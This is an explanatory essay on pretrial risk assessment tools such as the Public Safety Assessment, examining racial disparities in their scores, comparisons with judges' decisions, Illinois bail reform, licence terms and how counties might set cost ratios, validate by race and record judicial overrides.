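Researchers often check a tool for racial bias by comparing its AUC for each race, or by testing whether each score corresponds to the same rearrest rate across races. These checks would reveal a PSA score that misled judges about the chance of an arrest. They can't reveal biased policing, because both assume that arrests accurately record crime. Figures that combine all defendants reveal even less. For example, the Kentucky figures that Pollanen cites for the PSA are not broken down by race. Pollanen recommends publishing precision and the number needed to detain for each group.

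In the Dane County trial, the county's release matrix made more mistakes than the commissioner for non-white defendants, but that comparison tests the matrix, not the PSA's scores on their own.

Faddoul and colleagues think the PSA's developers did not deal with racial disparities explicitly, although the developers left out race, ethnicity and geography. They propose a tool that attaches an error rate to every prediction and leaves the decision to the judge when that rate is too high. Judges would then decide more of the cases from whichever group the tool predicts less accurately, and whether that helps the group depends on the judges.

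It is hard to know how many more inputs to remove. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) examined 12 facts that pretrial tools commonly use, such as earlier felony convictions and missed court dates. All 12 differed between Black and white New York defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and nearly all raised Black defendants' scores. Removing every input that shows such a difference would leave nothing to predict with, but removing only a few could make the tool ignore facts that distinguish low-risk from high-risk people, as a score based only on neighbourhood does.

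Arnold and colleagues adjust the inputs instead. Suppose that, among people with the same potential, Black defendants have on average 0.4 more convictions than white defendants, and the score adds 5 points of risk for each conviction. Convictions then account for 2 points of the gap in scores. Subtracting 0.4 from every Black defendant's count removes those 2 points. If the score is a weighted sum of its inputs, making the corresponding adjustment to each input removes the whole gap.

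In New York, an ordinary score of this kind rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points riskier than white defendants with the same potential. The adjusted score had no gap, and its average squared error was 12 per cent lower. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but the gain in accuracy came from a separate correction for the missing outcomes of jailed people. That correction alone cut the error by about 12.5 per cent and hardly changed the gap. Adjusting for race removed the gap but made the score very slightly less accurate.

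The adjustment requires the tool to know each defendant's race, so two people of different races with identical records get different scores. Arnold and colleagues say the adjustment's legal standing is unclear. An ordinary tool risks a claim of disparate impact, while the adjusted tool risks a claim of unequal treatment. Adjusted scores would also usually fail calibration within groups, because the same score would correspond to a higher measured risk for a Black defendant than for a white one.

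### The tool against the judges

A county deciding whether to adopt a tool needs to compare the tool's disparities with those of the judges it would advise. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the same New York records to apply their method to two algorithms. One used decision trees, like Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm, and the other was a simpler formula inspired by the PSA. Neither used race. The researchers set both to release 73 per cent of defendants, as the judges did.

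| Who decides | White–Black gap in release rates, in points | Gap between people with the same potential, in points |
|---|---|---|
| New York's judges | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| PSA-style formula | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Decision trees | 10.4 | 7.9 |

Both algorithms were worse than the judges by this measure. Missing outcomes do not explain the difference, because the estimate for the decision trees was just 1.2 points lower when the researchers used data only from released people.

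At New York's release rate, most of the algorithm's gap comes from its treatment of people who would miss court or be rearrested. The researchers' estimates imply that the decision trees would release 65 per cent of white defendants in this group and 49 per cent of Black defendants. Among people who would do neither, the trees would release about 85 per cent of white and 83 per cent of Black defendants. Someone worried about needless jail will find this less troubling than the 7.9-point gap suggests, but someone who thinks equally risky people should have the same chance of release will not.

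Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm does not necessarily contradict this, even though it would jail almost the same share of minorities as the judges did. It would jail slightly more Black and slightly fewer Hispanic people, and because Arnold and colleagues count white Hispanic people as white, that shift would widen the gap they measure.

The algorithms' gap also grew as they released fewer people, and became undetectable only when they released almost everyone. A tool will therefore do less racial harm if a county uses it to empty its jail than if the county uses it to fill the jail with people it scores as riskier.

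These comparisons assume that the tool makes the decision, but in court a judge usually does, and may apply the tool's advice unevenly. Kentucky's judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, while in Dane County the printout hardly changed racial differences. Neither result will necessarily hold in another county. If judges followed a PSA-style tool closely, it would widen the racial gap in a court like New York's, but it could narrow the gap in a court whose judges treated equally risky people much more unequally than New York's do. A county would therefore have to measure how its own judges treat equally risky people first.

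## Conditions for using the tools in court

American courts use risk tools to score more than a million defendants a year, according to Pollanen. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. An undated count by campaigners, *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, found one of the common national tools in use throughout 11 states and in 178 other counties. It also found that more than 50 counties had built or modified their own tools.

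The PSA is free to use under a licence. APPR's *Terms of Use* bar a court from presenting the scores as the only reason for a decision and require that the judge always makes the final decision. The owner, the Arnold foundation, can ask a county for proof that it follows the rules. If the proof doesn't satisfy the foundation, the county has seven days to stop using the PSA name. The foundation can also withdraw the licence without a reason.

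### Illinois after cash bail

Illinois judges stopped setting cash bail on 18 September 2023, two months after the state's Supreme Court upheld the Pretrial Fairness Act by five votes to two, as Capitol News Illinois reported. A judge can now detain someone only if the charge is one the act lists and the prosecutor files a petition. The prosecutor must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the person very probably committed the offence, that they are dangerous or likely to flee, and that no condition of release would deal with the risk.

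The Illinois General Assembly's *Determining the amount of bail and conditions of release* allows judges to use a regularly validated risk tool to help them choose conditions of release. The defence lawyer must be given the scoring system and can challenge the tool's validity in court. According to the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice's *Key Accomplishments of the Pretrial Fairness Act* (2023), a tool also can't be the sole basis for jailing anyone.

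Another section, the Illinois General Assembly's *Statewide risk-assessment tool*, allows the state's Supreme Court to adopt one tool for all of Illinois. It defines a risk tool as a validated instrument that "demonstrates reduced instances" of missed court dates or prevents crime. This standard is hard to meet because validation studies usually show only that a score predicts these outcomes. In the Dane County trial, giving the commissioner the PSA printout had little effect on defendants' behavior. Read strictly, the definition might exclude the PSA, which most Illinois courts use.

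Volunteers watched detention hearings in Chicago for 28 days in May and June 2025. Segal, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Changing Landscapes*, matched their notes to 167 hearings and found that judges had ordered jail in 74 per cent of them. Among defendants who scored 1 for missed court and 1 or 2 for new criminal activity, judges jailed 59 per cent and put another 22 per cent on electronic monitors.

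Those percentages seem to rest on only about 46 people. The researchers belong to the network that campaigned for the Act. The volunteers saw only cases in which a prosecutor had asked for detention, so the figures don't show what usually happens to people with low scores. But the court's own figures for detention overall are similar. Since the Act took effect, Cook County judges have granted 69 per cent of detention petitions in felony cases that didn't involve domestic violence.

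Segal and colleagues conclude that the judges were ignoring the tool. Another explanation is that the judges were worried about gun possession, which the tool barely counts. In two-thirds of the hearings, the main charge was possessing a gun, not using one. A 19-year-old with no record who is caught with an unlicensed pistol gets 2 points for his age and no others unless the county lists the offence as violent. He scores 1 for missed court dates and 2 for new criminal activity. The hearings can't show whether the judges were right to see more risk than the PSA scores indicated, because the people they jailed had little chance to reoffend.

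### Federal pressure and other laws

In August 2025, President Trump signed *Taking Steps to End Cashless Bail to Protect Americans*, an order that gave the Attorney General 30 days to list the places that had "substantially eliminated" cash bail for crimes that clearly threaten public safety. Federal agencies were to identify which of those places' funds they could suspend or end, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Steps to End Cashless Bail* (2025). It is not clear whether any county has lost money as a result.

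The order applies to places that have given up cash bail, whether or not they use a risk tool. A county that leaves money out of its release matrix, as the PSA's sponsors advise, hasn't eliminated cash bail if its judges can still order it. But the Attorney General decides which places go on the list, so a cautious county might keep money in its matrix.

Some states have made detention easier. In November 2025, Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires judges to deny bail to people accused of certain serious crimes, including murder and aggravated sexual assault, if prosecutors show that no bail would protect the public or bring the accused back to court. The same year, North Carolina abolished release on a written promise to appear. Other laws regulate the tools. Since 2019, Idaho has required the data and records behind a pretrial tool to be open to the public, and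 its makers can't withhold them as trade secrets. In the European Union, the AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but not systems that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime.

### Who wants the tools, and who doesn't

The PSA's owner wants to reduce detention while "keeping high-risk defendants off the streets", according to Arnold Ventures' *Criminal Justice* (2025). In support of the PSA, APPR argues that judges already consider the same facts, and that a published point system shows everyone how those facts add up.

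Some reformers see risk assessment tools as the way to end cash bail. Many courts use a bail schedule, which sets a bail amount for each charge before anyone has considered the individual defendant. In the R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026), Lisel Petis proposes replacing these schedules with individual review and requiring a validated tool at the earliest bail decision, though never as the sole basis for detention. Burns argues in a law journal that Illinois should make tools mandatory because its law relies too heavily on categories of offence. The Chicago hearings suggest that a mandate might not be enough, since judges there already had the scores.

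In July 2018, more than 100 civil rights and community groups, led by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, published a joint statement against the tools. They argued that data from unequal policing would carry that inequality into the scores and make it look neutral. They said that if courts used a tool anyway, it should never recommend detention, outside experts should validate it regularly, defence lawyers should be able to challenge it, and the community should oversee it.

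The Pretrial Justice Institute promoted risk tools for years as a replacement for cash bail. In February 2020 it withdrew its support, saying the tools could no longer be part of a fair pretrial system because their data reflected racism in policing and the courts.

APPR's guidance now meets several of the conditions from 2018. It keeps detention out of the release matrix and calls for regular validation, and the points are public. The objection to the data remains, and no rule about using the scores can answer it. But as Mayson argued, a judge who predicts without a tool also relies on the past.

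The bail industry has opposed the tools because they threaten to replace its product. In 2018 California passed a law to abolish cash bail and make counties use a validated risk tool. Bail companies paid for a campaign to put the law to a referendum, arguing among other things that computer predictions would discriminate, and voters rejected the law in November 2020. Some civil rights groups also opposed it because they feared it would give judges too much power to detain people.

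Prosecutors disagree about how much risk to accept, and a better risk score would not settle that dispute. Krasner told his staff in Philadelphia to stop asking for cash bail in many cases, while several Illinois state's attorneys sued to block the Pretrial Fairness Act. According to Segal and colleagues, the Cook County state's attorney, Eileen O'Neill Burke, requires her staff to make a scripted objection whenever a judge chooses electronic monitoring over jail. Her office argues that people on monitors could reoffend during the two periods of free movement they get by law each week.

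### What a flag may lead to

Most violence flags are wrong, so a county can limit the damage by restricting what a flag leads to. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research tells counties to keep detention and money out of the release matrix. Davis County does this, but Mesa County's example does not. The advice is a recommended "best practice" rather than a core requirement, so a county that puts detention in its matrix may still comply with the licence.

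Even if the matrix leaves out detention, the scores can still affect the decision to detain, because the judge sees the same printout. Illinois law mentions the tools in connection with conditions of release. Segal and colleagues doubt that the tools are fair, but they expect judges to consider the scores at detention hearings too, because a low score helps the defence there.

A county could also let a low score lead straight to release. Petis suggests that jail or pretrial staff could release eligible people before they see a judge, and Kentucky's automatic programme did this for low-level offences. A tool used only this way can still lead to the release of somebody dangerous, but it can't put a harmless person in jail.

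### A county states its cost ratio

Whoever designs a release matrix has to decide how much harm to defendants is worth accepting to prevent a crime. Usually nobody writes that figure down, and no county seems to have published one, so voters can't dispute it.

The county's judges release 5,000 people a year, and the police rearrest 300 of them for violence before their cases end. The violence flag marks 500 people, including 60 of those 300. Its precision is 12 per cent and its likelihood ratio is about 2, which is close to the results from New Mexico and Portland.

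After public hearings, the county council decides that one violent rearrest is as bad as six detentions that each last until the case ends. Jailing all 500 flagged people would mean 500 detentions. If that prevented all 60 violent rearrests, the benefit would equal avoiding 360 detentions (60 × 6). The harm exceeds the benefit, so the council rules that the matrix may not recommend detention because of a flag.

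One member of the council thinks the ratio should be ten. The benefit would then be up to 600, and the flag would pass if detention prevented at least 50 of the 60 rearrests, after subtracting any later violence that jail causes. It probably won't prevent that many if some of the 500 get out after a few weeks. The public can now see that the disagreement is about how bad a violent rearrest is and how well jail prevents it.

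| Violent rearrests that jail would prevent among the 500 | Lowest cost ratio at which detention is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 60 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 10 |
| 40 | 12.5 |
| 30 | 16.7 |

The same table can show how current practice weighs violent rearrests against detentions. If the county's judges already detained everyone with a flag, they would be acting as if a violent rearrest were at least 8.3 times as bad as a detention. Even a ratio of six favours detention far more than the answers to Stevenson and Mayson's survey do.

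Pollanen proposes that courts shouldn't use a violence label to support confident decisions to detain if its precision is below 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, a court detains five people to prevent one violent rearrest, so the rule makes sense for someone who thinks a violent rearrest is about five times as bad as a detention. A fixed floor is simpler than a published ratio of the two harms, but it leaves that judgement unstated.

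The council also considers weekly check-ins for flagged people. It judges a violent rearrest to be as bad as 50 orders to check in, so the check-ins must cut the risk of violent rearrest by more than 2 percentage points, from 12 to below 10 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 2 points, the county would need a trial with about 7,700 flagged people, which would take 15 years. It could run the trial with other counties, or acknowledge that its decision is a guess. Court reminders are much easier to test, because missed court dates are common. If reminders cut the rate of missed dates from 30 to 24 per cent, a trial with about 1,700 people would probably show it, and the county releases that many in four months.

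The licence fixes the points and the cut-off, so the county can't change the flag to fit its cost ratio. The one part of the tool it does control is the list of violent offences, which each county draws up at the start, according to APPR's *Implementing the PSA*. If Daniel's county took simple battery off the list, he would lose two points and his flag. A county that publishes its cost ratio should therefore also publish this list and the reasons for it.

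### What to print beside the label

Judges may think that a "yes" for violence means that violence is likely. The warning that Pollanen would print on risk reports assumes a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3 per cent, which don't match the PSA's results in New Mexico or Portland. A county should use its own figures, and it should give the rate for people without a flag as well. In the invented county, the printout could read:

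*Of every 100 people with this flag, the police rearrested 12 for violence before trial. Of every 100 people without it, they rearrested 5.*

The second sentence shows how little the flag adds. Without that sentence, a judge could mistake 12 in 100 for a very high risk or dismiss the flag as worthless.

APPR already advises courts to express scores as the likelihood of success. A judge would then read that 88 of every 100 flagged people were not rearrested for violence, which is the same information as saying that 12 were, but makes the usual outcome clear. No court seems to print the flag's precision beside it. A county that wants to add its own lines to the printout may need written permission, because the licence requires the printout to follow the owner's guidance. Leaving the flag off, as Portland does, also seems to need permission, because the core requirements include the flag.

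### Validation by race

A tool built on national data may work badly in a particular county, or work worse for one race than another. APPR tells counties to validate the PSA before using it, or after a year if they can't, and to repeat the validation every few years. Many have validated it, though not always before adoption. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* includes models by race and by gender, and researchers tested the PSA for predictive bias in Fulton County. California requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and to check for bias by race, ethnicity and gender.

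A small county may have too few cases to measure a flag's precision reliably. Suppose 50 Black defendants have a violence flag and the police rearrest six of them for violence. The precision is 12 per cent, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 6 to 24 per cent. If the figure for white defendants is 8 per cent, the county can't tell whether the flag means something different for the two groups. It could combine several years of cases or share data with its neighbours. Some counties can't start measuring precision because they, like Pennington County, have not recorded violent rearrests consistently.

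APPR also tells counties to measure disparities at least twice a year and to change their policies "to eliminate disparities", but it doesn't specify which ones. A county could aim for equal detention rates, equal error rates or equal treatment of people with the same score, but it usually can't achieve all three when base rates differ. It needs to choose a measure before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to report whichever looks best.

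### Recording when judges disagree

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges who overruled the tool made worse predictions than it did, and a few made better ones. A court can find out how its own judges compare with the tool only if it records the score, the decision and what happened next in each case.

Illinois has written part of this into law. A state board has to collect quarterly data from every county, including comparisons of judges' decisions with risk scores. Yet in 2025 the volunteers in Chicago were still writing down scores by hand and guessing defendants' race from their appearance, because the court did not publish either for each hearing.

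The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5249* (2026), introduced in February, would add judges' names to the board's data, along with how many detention petitions each had granted and refused. Judges who refused to detain somebody would have to explain why in writing. Publishing names could push judges towards detention, even though the data would count both kinds of decision, because only a released person can go on to commit a crime that makes the news. A court that wants its judges to learn from their overrides could instead give each of them a private report and publish only the totals. It should count low scorers whom judges detained as carefully as high scorers whom they released.

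### A trial first, and a date to stop

Validation shows whether a score predicts outcomes, but not whether showing it to a judge changes anything. Only the courts in Dane County and the four Utah counties are known to have tested this by randomly withholding the printout. Their results differed, so another county can't assume it would get the same result as either. It could run a trial cheaply while it introduces a tool, by giving judges the printout in a random half of cases for a year or two. Nobody would know whether the printout was useful until the trial was over, though defence lawyers might object that half of their clients were missing out.

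A county also needs to decide when to review its tool. People tend to demand strong evidence before changing a tool already in use, although nobody demanded such evidence before adopting it. Ben-Michael and colleagues built this bias into their search for a better violence flag. A renewal date would put the burden of proof on keeping the tool, which would lapse after, say, four years unless the county reviewed its precision, its results by race and the record of overrides, and voted to keep it.

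California's three-year rule requires a new study, which is weaker than requiring a new decision on whether to keep using the tool. No court seems to have set an expiry date for its tool. Portland came closest in January 2026, when Lovins and Magnuson validated the PSA there to help officials decide what to do next.
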